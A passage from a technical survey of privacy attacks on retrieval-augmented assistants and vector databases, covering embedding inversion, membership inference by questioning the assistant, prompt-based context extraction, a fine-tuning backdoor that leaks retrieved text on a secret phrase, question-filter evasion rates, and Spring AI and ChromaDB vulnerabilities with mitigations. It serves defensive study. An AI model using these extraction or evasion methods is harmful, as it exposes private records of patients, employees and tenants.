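All the attacks so far require the attacker either to query the victim's embedding model or to hold texts paired with its vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, which needs neither. The attacker has a large set of vectors from an unknown model and knows only that they represent text in, say, English.

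vec2vec translates these vectors into the space of a model the attacker can use. This is possible because different embedding models arrange meanings in similar ways. "Parental leave" will be near "maternity pay" and far from "jacket sales" in most of them, even though the numbers themselves are completely different.

The attacker embeds a separate collection of texts with their own model and trains a translator between the two sets. No text has to appear in both. The training rewards the translator for meeting several conditions:

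- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should end up near where it started.
- The similarities between vectors should stay the same after translation.

In an ablation on one pair of models, leaving out any of these conditions reduced the share of correct matches to zero.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked how often a translated vector was closest to the true vector for the same text, out of 8,192 candidates. For Wikipedia-based text, this happened 82% to 100% of the time between pairs of text embedding models. One pair also showed how many stolen vectors the attacker needs:

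| Stolen vectors used in training | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

A small company's store may therefore be too small for the attack, while a large hosting provider would have more than enough vectors.

The results were much weaker on hospital records. For translations between models built on different underlying networks, the correct match ranked first only 1% to 60% of the time. The translators had also been trained on a million vectors that the unknown model produced from Wikipedia-based text. An attacker who stole only a hospital's store would have to train on the hospital's own vectors, which could work better or worse.

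To recover text from the translated vectors, Jha and colleagues used zero-shot inversion, which does not require training an inverter for the particular embedding model. The method queries an embedding model, but after translation the attacker can use their own. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information, including names, dates and financial details, from as many as 80% of emails.

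That figure comes from only 50 emails, and GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything. One email said that an expense report was ready for approval, and the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. This would help an attacker who wants to know what an email is about, but it reveals much less than Vec2Text, which recovered 92% of texts exactly.

The attacker can also skip reconstruction and compare the translated vectors with a list of labels. For each hospital record, Jha and colleagues picked the 10 closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. When vectors were translated between models built on different networks, at least one of the 10 descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records. The same method with the right embedding model succeeded for 76% to 100% of records.

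### What each attack requires

| Attack | What the attacker holds | Queries to the victim's embedding model | Text tested | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | a vector, and millions of texts with vectors from the same model | up to 3,200 per text, plus training | up to 128 tokens | 92% exact at 32 tokens (GTR-base), 8% at 81 tokens (ada-002) |
| Zero2Text | a vector | about 2,180 per text | reconstructions of up to 32 tokens | ROUGE-L of 17–26 |
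| Masked diffusion | a vector, and two million texts with vectors from the same model | none after training | 32 tokens | at best 13% exact |
| vec2vec with zero-shot inversion | tens of thousands of vectors or more | none | emails and tweets | some information from up to 80% of 50 emails |

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) states that every reconstruction attack it compares needs either access to the embedding model or leaked texts paired with their vectors. The vec2vec method needs neither, so keeping the embedding model secret makes inversion harder but doesn't rule it out.

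### Long chunks, specialist terms and stored text

These attacks probably would not recover much from a typical document store. The default chunk in OpenAI's file-search tool is 800 tokens, 25 times as long as the texts in the best-known results. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, and exact recovery was already rare at 81. An attacker might still learn what an 800-token chunk is about, but no experiment covered here shows that they could read its text.

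Specialist material can also be harder to recover. Vec2Text did poorly on detailed clinical terms, and code had the lowest exact-match rates for all three models that Elaasar and Lopes tested. However, Zero2Text scored almost the same on medical abstracts as on general web text with text-embedding-3-small.

Many stores keep each chunk of text beside its embedding, so a thief can read the text without inverting the vectors. Protecting only the vectors in such a store would leave the text exposed.

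### Where only the vectors are exposed

Some systems store the vectors separately from the text. Morris and colleagues describe hosted databases to which customers send only embeddings. The service returns the position of the best match, and the customer looks up the text on their own computer. The hosting company, or anyone who breaks into it, then has a large collection of vectors and a reason to invert them.

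Elaasar and Lopes mention organisations that keep embeddings instead of text to comply with data minimisation policies, which require them to store no more personal data than they need. Vectors can also leak from memory or while passing between services. A company that deletes an employee's file but forgets to delete the file's vectors has a similar problem, because it may believe the information is gone.

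The objection about length is weaker for stores of short texts. A semantic cache embeds users' questions, and a question like "How many weeks do I get if I adopt?" is well within the length range where Vec2Text works. Recovering it could reveal an adoption the employee has told nobody about.

### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random amount to every number in a vector:

noisy vector = E(x) + λε

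Each number in ε is random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base with 10 rounds of correction. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first 10 results. The second column is an estimate for a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, using 1/√(1 + 768λ²):

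| λ | Similarity to the original vector | Search quality | BLEU of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.302 | 80 |
| 0.001 | above 0.99 | 0.302 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, the defence appears very effective, removing most of the recovered wording while reducing search quality by 2%. The paper's main text also describes λ = 0.1 as preserving search, but that value would make search useless and appears to be a misprint for 0.001.

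The test probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker had trained Vec2Text on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might help the attacker. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) develops an attack on noisy vectors. The attacker first trains a model to remove noise, using only noisy vectors, and then trains an inverter on the cleaned vectors and their texts.

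Kim and colleagues tested noise based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the input. Its strength depends on a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. On medical abstracts, with text-embedding-3-small and the budget divided by the number of dimensions, Zero2Text obtained these ROUGE-L scores against one form of the noise:

| Budget per dimension | ROUGE-L |
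|---|---|
| No defence | 25.6 |
| 4 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 13.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that such defences fail. That seems fair for the weaker settings but less so for the strongest, where the score nearly halved. The paper does not report how well search worked with the noise added, so an operator can't tell from these results whether a useful setting exists.

Noise can hide a record's exact wording, but even with better tuning it can't hide the subject without breaking the search. A search finds vectors close to a question, and an attacker who has stolen the vectors and can use the same embedding model can do the same with a list of diagnoses. If a doctor can still find records about cancer using the noisy vectors, so can the attacker.

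### Quantisation, secret rotations and encryption

Quantisation, which saves space by storing each number with less precision, is sometimes suggested as a privacy measure, but a rough calculation gives little reason to expect it to protect the text. In a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, most lie between −0.15 and 0.15. Rounding them to 256 evenly spaced levels, or 8 bits each, causes a typical error of about 0.0003. That is smaller than the noise at λ = 0.001, which left most of the text recoverable.

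Keeping only the sign of each number distorts the vector far more. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the similarity to the original falls to about 0.80. This would probably defeat an inverter trained on full vectors, but it would also affect search quality. The attacker could then quantise their own training vectors in the same way, since quantisation involves no secret.

A secret rotation does involve one. The operator multiplies every stored vector and every question by the same secret matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles:

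cos(Qa, Qb) = cos(a, b)

A search over the rotated vectors returns the same results as a search over the original ones. Vec2Text fails against the rotated vectors because the public embedding model returns unrotated vectors when the attacker queries it.

The protection fails once the attacker has enough pairs of texts and their rotated vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, 768 suitable pairs are enough to calculate Q exactly. An attacker who can both add documents and read vectors could create these pairs by uploading their own texts. ALGEN is designed to learn this kind of linear relationship from about 1,000 pairs.

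vec2vec may remove even that obstacle. To an attacker, a rotated store is much like one from an unknown embedding model, and its internal geometry is unchanged. Jha and colleagues worked with separately trained models, not deliberately rotated vectors, so whether their method would undo a secret rotation remains an open question.

Encryption offers stronger protection, but only while the data stays encrypted. Disk encryption, for example, doesn't stop someone who queries the running database.

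Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can read. Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal to compare text embeddings in this way. The ranking of search results should stay nearly the same, so the main drawback is computing time. An exhaustive search of 120 million vectors with 768 numbers each requires about 92 billion multiplications, and each is far slower on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones. An approximate index would normally shorten the search, but it is difficult to use here because encryption hides which vectors are likely matches from the server.

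Most operators can address part of the problem more easily by leaving vectors out of the database's replies, since an application that only needs the matching text has no reason to receive them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend applying the same access controls and retention periods to embeddings as to the text they came from. Under that rule, operators who delete a document must also delete its vectors.

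## Finding out which documents are stored by asking questions

A user who can't read the vectors may still be able to find out whether a particular document is in the store by asking the assistant about it. This is membership inference, an attack on confidentiality that uses the read path. The attacker usually has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the system's operator has one too.

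### When presence is sensitive

Knowing that a document is in a store matters when the store covers a particular group of people or a confidential matter. The presence of a patient's file in a hospital's store can reveal a diagnosis, and a company that finds its unsigned contract in a competitor's store learns that somebody leaked it. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions patient records, contracts and internal compliance documents as cases in which confirming presence could breach privacy. By contrast, learning that a science assistant's store contains a published article reveals little.

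The method also has a legitimate use. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) point out in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* that a document's owner could use it in court to show that somebody had put the document in a RAG system without permission.

### Asking directly

Anderson and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind designed for RAG. The attacker pastes the text of a document into the chat and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it appears in the context. The pasted text also serves as the search query, and the search returned the document more than 95% of the time when it was in the store.

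The researchers used patients' questions to doctors and emails from the energy company Enron. For each dataset, they put 8,000 texts in the store and left out 2,000. The true-positive rate is the share of stored texts that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of absent texts that it wrongly reports as stored:

| Model | Medical, true positives | Medical, false positives | Enron, true positives | Enron, false positives |
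|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

Flan's perfect true-positive rate is less impressive than it looks, because the model also said yes to most of the absent texts.

As a defence, Anderson and colleagues told the model not to answer questions about whether a text appears in its context. On the medical data, Llama's true-positive rate fell from 95% to 9%. Flan's fell only from 100% to 67%, while its false-positive rate dropped from 61% to 2%. The instruction helped the attacker in one respect, because a "yes" from Flan became much stronger evidence that the text was in the store.

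### The interrogation attack

A question about the model's context is also easy for a filter to recognise. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid this by asking about the document's subject. Their interrogation attack has five steps:

1. A language model reads the attacker's copy and writes a one-sentence summary of its subject.
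2. It also writes 30 yes-or-no questions about details in the document.
3. A second model reads the document and records the correct answers.
4. The attacker sends the assistant each question with the summary in front, which helps the search find the document.
5. The attacker compares the replies with the correct answers and calculates a score.

The score is:

S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) / n

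n is the number of questions, and λ sets the penalty for each "I don't know". That reply is stronger evidence that the document is not stored than a wrong answer is, because it suggests that the search found nothing relevant.

Suppose λ is 1. If the document is in the store, the assistant might answer 26 of the 30 questions correctly and say "I don't know" to two, for a score of (26 − 2) / 30 = 0.8. Without the document, it might get nine right and say "I don't know" to 15, for a score of −0.2. The attacker also needs similar documents known to be absent, to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence that a document is present.

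### Detection by filters and success rates

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents: NFCorpus, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS. They used 1,000 documents from each collection that were in the store and 1,000 that were not. The system rewrote each question before searching and retrieved three documents for it.

They compared the attack with direct questions and two other methods. S²MIA supplies the first half of the document and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. MBA hides some of the document's words and asks the system to fill them in. Two filters checked the questions: GPT-4o with instructions to spot attempts to probe the context, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product. The last three columns give true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, across four language models:

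| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera | NFCorpus | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 16% | – | – | – |
| S²MIA | 63% | 7% | 5–21% | 2–18% | 7–28% |
| MBA | 93% | 97% | 14–37% | 24–48% | 40–80% |
| Interrogation | 1% | 5% | 51–90% | 26–52% | 67–91% |

The last three columns have no rates for the direct question because the answer is only yes or no, so the attacker has no threshold to adjust.

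With Llama 3.1, MBA identified more documents than the interrogation attack on TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS. When the system did not rewrite questions, MBA did better on all three collections, identifying 75% to 99% of stored documents, compared with 33% to 78% for the interrogation attack. Rewriting questions therefore gives some protection against MBA, which depends on exact wording, but little against the interrogation attack's ordinary questions.

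The attack may also be easier to detect than the 1% figure suggests. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a GPT-4 filter flagged 7% of the attack's questions on NFCorpus, 12% on TREC-COVID and 44% on SCIDOCS, compared with 3% to 15% of benign questions.

Many of the attack's errors occur because the assistant can answer the questions without the document. In one case, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about an absent document from its training alone. This should happen less with private files. However, Naseh and colleagues found that absent documents scored higher when the store contained something very similar. They had removed near-duplicates before the tests, but a law firm may hold dozens of versions of the same contract, and the attack could have trouble telling whether a particular version is stored.

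### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers usually test equal numbers of stored and absent documents, but a real attacker may have a long list of candidates, few of which are in the store. With Phi-4 on NFCorpus, the interrogation attack was 94.5% accurate at a false-positive rate of 10%. Half of the test documents were in the store, so its true-positive rate must have been 99% ((99 + 90) / 2 = 94.5).

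Now suppose an attacker checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are in the store. These are the expected results at three thresholds, using the measured rates:

| False-positive rate | Stored documents found | False alarms | Share of "stored" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 71 | 50 | 59% |

At the first threshold, the attack classifies about 90% of documents correctly, yet 10 out of 11 "stored" verdicts are wrong. Guessing that every document is absent would be 99% accurate without identifying any stored documents. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore more informative than accuracy, although with 1,000 absent documents, a false-positive rate of 0.5% is based on only five errors.

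The attacker's prior suspicion matters too. If p is the probability that a document is in the store before the attack, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate, then a "stored" verdict is right with probability:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If an attacker already thinks a particular contract is as likely to be stored as not, p = 0.5. Even at the 10% threshold, a "stored" verdict would be right 91% of the time. The attack is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion about one file than for searching through thousands.

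### Five questions instead of 30

Thirty detailed questions about one document could attract attention. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the number to five with MEntA, which asks open questions instead of yes-or-no ones. A small model splits each answer into claims and checks whether the attacker's copy of the document supports them. The score is the share of answers with at least one supported claim, minus the share of refusals.

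At a false-positive rate of 1%, MEntA identified 31% to 91% of stored documents across the same three collections and four language models. Naseh and colleagues achieved a similar range with 30 questions, though the set-ups differed. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the interrogation attack to five questions, it identified no documents at the same false-positive rate in 11 of 12 settings, probably because five yes-or-no answers produce so few possible scores. If more than 1% of absent documents get the top score by chance, no threshold that identifies any documents can keep false positives down to 1%.

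Nguyen and colleagues describe MEntA's questions as free of templates, but their example question begins with a standard instruction to answer from the context or say "I don't know". If every question starts this way, a simple text filter could look for that instruction.

### Getting the system to repeat its documents

Extraction goes further than membership inference because it gets the assistant to reveal stored text that the attacker doesn't have. A typical prompt combines words that retrieve the wanted passages with a command to repeat everything in the context. An attacker with no particular target can use random web text for the first part. Tran and colleagues describe an automated version that uses each leaked passage to write the next question, gradually covering more of the store.

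The success rate can be high, but it depends on the attacker's access. Tran and colleagues cite an attack by Peng and colleagues (2025) that leaked documents in up to 94% of cases. The attacker had tampered with the language model during fine-tuning so that a secret phrase would make it output what it had retrieved. A user who can only ask questions couldn't do this.

Extraction is generally harder than membership inference because the model has to reproduce the text. It is also easier to detect, and the GPT-4o filter used by Naseh and colleagues flagged 93% to 100% of the extraction prompts they tried. Like reconstruction from stolen vectors, extraction can reveal a document's contents, but it doesn't require direct access to the database.

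Researchers have extended both kinds of attack to systems that retrieve images. *ImageAuditor* (2026) presents a membership inference attack on image-based RAG, and *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) evaluates membership inference and attempts to recover image captions. A caption could reveal more than the image, for instance by stating the diagnosis for an X-ray.

### Screening questions and limiting repetition

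*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, finds a gap between the defences that researchers have proposed and those that are mature. One defence is to screen questions for attacks, but the screening tool Lakera flagged 13% of ordinary questions to a medical chatbot, more than twice the rate at which it flagged questions from the interrogation attack.

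Mirabel, which Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, propose, looks at similarity scores instead of wording. An attacker's question tends to be extremely close to one document and no closer than usual to the rest. Mirabel takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of the question's similarities to all n documents except the closest, and sets a threshold:

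τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

The operator chooses c. If c is 2.97, about 5% of ordinary questions should exceed the threshold. With this value, 10,000 documents, an average similarity of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.60. If the closest document scores above the threshold, Mirabel removes it and the system answers from the others.

A legitimate question can also closely match one document. Nguyen and colleagues found that Mirabel caught 45% to 99% of MEntA's questions but also flagged 52% to 88% of legitimate ones. They attribute these false alarms to their test collections, in which questions relate to specific documents. A company's store is probably similar, so an employee asking about parental leave could be denied the one document that answers her question.

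An operator could also limit how often one account retrieves the same document. This should work against an attack that sends 30 questions beginning with the same summary. However, an attack that sends only five looks much like an employee asking about a policy, and an attacker can use several accounts.

Where users have different permissions, the metadata filter is a better defence. If it excludes documents the user isn't allowed to see before the search, their contents can't affect the answers, although result counts or response times may still leak information between tenants. The filter can't help when an assistant answers every user from the same private records.

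### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Kim and colleagues tested on stored vectors, can also limit how much any single document affects the system's answers. Let D and D′ be two stores that differ by one document, M the system and S any set of possible outputs. The system satisfies differential privacy with a budget of ε if:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

This limits membership inference. If S is the set of outputs from which an attacker concludes that a document is in the store, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most 7.4% of stored documents.

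Arzanipour and colleagues argue that a differentially private retriever is enough, because the language model can't reveal more about the store than the retriever gives it. They are correct, but a retriever that returns the original text can hardly be both useful and differentially private. Differential privacy limits the probability of returning a document to e^ε times what it would be if the document weren't in the store. That probability is zero, so the retriever could never return the document. A common relaxation allows only a tiny extra probability.

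Many systems therefore add the protection while the model writes. *ScoreShield* (2026) explains that these systems have the model work from several documents and combine the results under a private rule. Like RobustRAG, which protects against poisoning by combining separate answers, this method works best when several documents agree. It works poorly for information that appears in only one file, such as a leave policy, because the guarantee requires the answer to be nearly the same without that file.

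The privacy budget also has to cover all the questions together. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, warns that a guarantee for one answer doesn't limit what a series of answers reveals. By the simplest method of combining budgets, 30 answers at ε = 2 each add up to ε = 60.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports useful answers to hundreds of questions with a total privacy budget of about 10. But e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the formula does not rule out an attacker identifying every stored document. Actual attacks may identify far fewer, but the guarantee offers little reassurance.

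Noise weakened attacks in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The AUC of the interrogation attack, with five questions, fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance. MEntA still scored 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 without noise.

One method in *Private-RAG* uses a document's privacy budget only when the system retrieves that document, so the budget lasts longer. However, the interrogation attack makes the system retrieve the same document again and again, which would use up its budget quickly. If the system then stops using the document, an attacker could make the leave policy, for example, unavailable to everyone by repeatedly asking about it.

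## Access-control failures in Spring AI and ChromaDB

A metadata filter keeps one user's documents from another only if the software enforces it. Two disclosures in 2026 described failures of that enforcement. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, users could rewrite the filter meant to restrict them. In ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, anyone who could reach the Python server over a network could run their own code on it without an account.

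### Spring AI: a filter the user could rewrite

A search in Spring AI can include a filter, such as a condition that the tenant label must be "alpha". The framework translates the filter into the query language of whichever database holds the vectors. The affected versions had the same kind of flaw as SQL injection. They pasted the filter's values into the query as text between quotation marks, so if a value contained a quotation mark, the database treated that mark as the end of the value and parsed the rest as part of the condition.

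An attacker doesn't have to control the tenant label to get around it. Suppose an application takes the tenant from the employee's login and lets her choose only a department. The filter requires:

tenant matches AND department matches

If she can smuggle an alternative condition into the department value, the database reads:

(tenant matches AND department matches) OR alternative

The brackets are there because AND takes precedence over OR. Any record that meets the alternative condition now passes, whichever tenant owns it, so the other company's leave policy from the worked example could appear in her results again. A drop-down menu of departments doesn't prevent this, because she can change the value her browser sends.

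Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes this flaw in code that several vector stores share, which puts the values into JSONPath, a language for selecting records by their labels. The second flaw, CVE-2026-22730, is in the code for the MariaDB database, and Spring (2026) warns that it lets attackers bypass the filter and run SQL commands of their choice. SecureLayer7 (2026), the security company that found both flaws, reports that the PostgreSQL and Oracle stores use the shared code.

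The MariaDB flaw can let an attacker delete stored text as well as read it. If an application lets users delete their own documents by filter, a condition that is always true would delete everyone's. SecureLayer7 warns that an attacker could wipe the whole store this way, so the flaw threatens integrity and availability in addition to confidentiality.

SecureLayer7's write-up shows that Spring AI's MariaDB search code safely passed the question's vector and the distance threshold as bound parameters, which the database receives separately from the command and never interprets as part of it. The framework inserted only the filter into the command as plain text. Application developers had little reason to suspect this, since SecureLayer7 found that programs following the patterns in Spring AI's documentation were vulnerable.

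Sources differ on whether the attacker needs to log in. Spring's description of the JSONPath flaw refers to authenticated users, but the severity score in OSV's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, is based on the attacker needing no privileges. The answer must depend on the application, since a public search page doesn't require a login but an internal assistant usually does.

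### Later fixes to the same filters

SecureLayer7 reported both flaws on 31 December 2025, and Spring released fixes 76 days later, on 17 March 2026. The advisories state that no further steps are necessary after upgrading. That was true of those two flaws, but Spring soon had to fix the filter code again:

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | What the framework failed to escape | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
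| CVE-2026-22729 | 17 March | values in JSONPath queries | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-22730 | 17 March | values in MariaDB queries | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-22738 | 26 March | keys in SimpleVectorStore | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
| CVE-2026-40967 | 27 April | keys and values in several stores | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |

A key is the name of a label, such as "department", and a value is what the label holds. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) reports that an attacker who controls a key in that store can run arbitrary code, which is far worse than seeing a forbidden document. The flaw affects only applications that let users supply the key, which is presumably less common than letting them supply a value. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) covers several other translators with the original problem. Both fixes require a later upgrade than the one in March.

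Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* traces the problem to the store classes. The PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase stores joined the translated filter directly to their SQL commands, so any flaw in the translation carried over into the database query. Tenable lists the deletion of arbitrary rows among the consequences.

The same mistake has appeared outside Spring. In September 2026, Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026) reported a critical SQL injection flaw in an add-on for the Drupal website system. The add-on built vector store queries from filter values without sufficiently sanitizing them.

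SecureLayer7 advised companies that couldn't upgrade at once to accept only filter values from a fixed list. This check is worth keeping after the upgrade, since a company with 12 departments needs to accept only those 12 values. Some databases can also enforce the tenant rule themselves. PostgreSQL, for instance, can apply a condition to every query a given database user makes on a table. A rewritten filter could then still select the wrong documents, but only from the employee's own company. An attacker who can run arbitrary SQL may still get around the rule if it relies on a setting the attacker can change.

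### ChromaToast: code that runs before the login check

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), published by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a flaw in ChromaDB's database server, registered as CVE-2026-45829. ChromaDB can compute embeddings itself, so a request to create a collection (a named group of entries) can specify an embedding model. The server downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish one.

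Some models come with program code, and a setting in the request tells the server whether to run it. The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker publishes a model containing malicious code, then asks the server to create a collection with that model and allow its code to run. The request contains no credentials.
2. The server downloads the model and runs the code.
3. The server checks the credentials, finds none and rejects the request.

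The login check works but runs too late to stop the attacker, who can read whatever the server process can, including passwords for other services and all the data on disk. An administrator reading the logs might see only a failed request.

On the three axes, ChromaToast harms all three security properties, takes place in storage, and requires unusually little access. The attacker needs only a network connection to the database, which is less than an ordinary user has, and ends with control of the server. That connection is hard to get if the database accepts requests only from the company's own application.

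Moving the login check to the start would stop people without accounts, but not users who can log in. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in which a user with permission to update a collection can make the server load a malicious model, even though the server checks credentials first. In a store shared by many customers, one of them could therefore take over the server that holds everyone's data. Tonglet recommends moving the check and removing the dangerous settings from requests, and Hadrian, another security company, proposes a patch that does both.

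### Disclosure dates and whether a fix exists

Tonglet first wrote to ChromaDB's developers on 17 February 2026 and tried again on 24 February, 5 March (through an industry group for sharing security information) and 16 April. HiddenLayer published the flaw on 18 May after receiving no response. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, claims to have reported the flaw to the developers in November 2025 and received no reply.

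The flaw entered ChromaDB in version 1.0.0. Tonglet describes it as unpatched in version 1.5.8, which left some doubt about whether version 1.5.9 fixed it. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-45829* does not settle the question, but notes that 1.5.9 came out about two weeks before the disclosure. TrueCharts' *Changelog*, from a project that packages software for home servers, confirms that 1.5.9 was available by 5 May.

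Hadrian reports that version 1.5.9 and the main development branch still contained the vulnerable code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), as updated on 29 May, lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected and gives no solution. A month later, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) named 1.5.9 as the last affected version. The record doesn't use OSV's separate field for a fixed version, so it doesn't confirm that the next version is safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), from 10 September, treats the flaw for users with accounts in the same way. Operators should therefore not assume that a version later than 1.5.9 is safe unless its release notes mention the fix.

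ChromaDB also has a server written in Rust, which ChromaToast doesn't affect. According to Tonglet, the standard start command and the official Docker images have used this server since version 1.0.0. Tonglet recommends switching to it or, failing that, allowing only trusted machines to connect to the Python server.

Sources also differ on ChromaToast's severity. CipherWatch's *ChromaDB CVSS 10.0 Pre-Auth RCE CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives the maximum score of 10.0, while OSV gives 9.3. OSV's calculation records that only proof-of-concept exploit code is known, which lowers the score and probably explains the difference.

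### What the 73% measures

Many reports about ChromaToast cite a figure of 73% but use it to mean different things. CipherWatch writes that about 73% of ChromaDB deployments are exposed to the internet, while Daily Security Review writes that about 73% of exposed deployments run a vulnerable version.

Tonglet's original claim is narrower. HiddenLayer searched for ChromaDB servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and 73% of those it found were running version 1.0.0 or later. The figure doesn't cover deployments that aren't on the internet, so CipherWatch's version is wrong. Daily Security Review's version is closer, but the 73% doesn't distinguish between the Python server and the Rust server, which isn't vulnerable.

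In the scan, 73% of servers were running version 1.0.0 or later, but those using Rust are not open to ChromaToast. If 600 of every 1,000 servers scanned ran these versions with Rust, only 130, or 13% of the total, would be open to it. The true share could be anywhere from almost none to 73%, but it is probably well below the maximum because the official Docker images all use Rust.

ChromaToast doesn't affect the other 27% of servers, but they may still have the flaw that lets users with accounts run code, which goes back to version 0.4.17. The 73% can't be converted into a count of exposed stores because Tonglet doesn't report how many servers were found, or how many would let a stranger read their documents without exploiting any flaw.

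### Permission checks that ignored the tenant

Moving to the Rust server solves one problem but not another. On 12 June 2026, HiddenLayer published further flaws in ChromaDB, several of which let one tenant reach another's data:

| Flaw | Affected versions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45830 | Python, from 0.4.17 | the server finds a collection by its ID without checking who owns it |
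| CVE-2026-8828 | Rust, from 1.0.0 | the same |
| CVE-2026-45831 | from 0.5.0 | the role system checks the action but not the tenant |
| CVE-2026-45832 | Python, from 0.5.0 | an older interface never passes the tenant to the permission check |

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) quotes a comment in the Python code that explains the missing ownership check: "Given an id, we can uniquely identify the collection". This is correct, but the check is still needed because an ID doesn't establish whether the user may open the collection. The same flaw appears when a similarity search returns another company's document because it is the closest match.

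The attacker needs an account and the ID of someone else's collection, and with both can read, change or delete that collection. The IDs are normally too long to guess, but ChromaDB puts them in request URLs, so they may appear in logs or error messages. The severity score of 8.8 includes harm to confidentiality and integrity but not availability, although deleting a collection arguably harms availability too.

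In a separate advisory with the same title, HiddenLayer reports that the Rust server has the same flaw with every database it can use to store its records, including the one that Chroma Cloud, the developers' hosted service, uses. An operator who switches from the Python server to the Rust one to avoid ChromaToast therefore still can't rely on ChromaDB to keep tenants apart.

HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) examines the only role-based access control that comes with ChromaDB, which is also the one used in all the official examples. When an administrator gives a user permission to read from one tenant, the system records the permission without the tenant, so the user can read from every tenant. The server's debug log prints the requested tenant next to the word "granted", so a reviewer could easily believe that the system had checked the tenant.

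A stricter role system wouldn't be enough to protect the Python server. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) finds that the older V1 interface always passes an empty tenant to the permission check, so even a well-written check has no tenant to compare. Operators can't switch this interface off.

Flaws like these also affect products that include ChromaDB. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45831* lists a component of its OpenShift AI platform as affected by the role flaw, and marks the flaw in its Enterprise Linux AI product as "Will not fix". A company that uses such a product may be running ChromaDB without having chosen it or even noticed it.

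### Filtering before or after the search

A correct tenant filter can still leak information if the system searches the whole store and then removes forbidden chunks, instead of searching only the permitted ones.

Filtering after the search gives poor results in a store with many tenants. Suppose 100 companies of equal size share a store, all with similar documents, and the system fetches 10 chunks per question. On average, only 0.1 of those chunks will belong to the employee's company, and about 90% of searches will return nothing (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Fetching 1,000 chunks would leave 10 on average, but about 46% of searches would still return fewer than 10.

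A user can also guess from the missing results that other tenants have documents on the subject, as in the two-company store. This matters little for a leave policy, but the mere existence of documents about an unannounced takeover is a secret.

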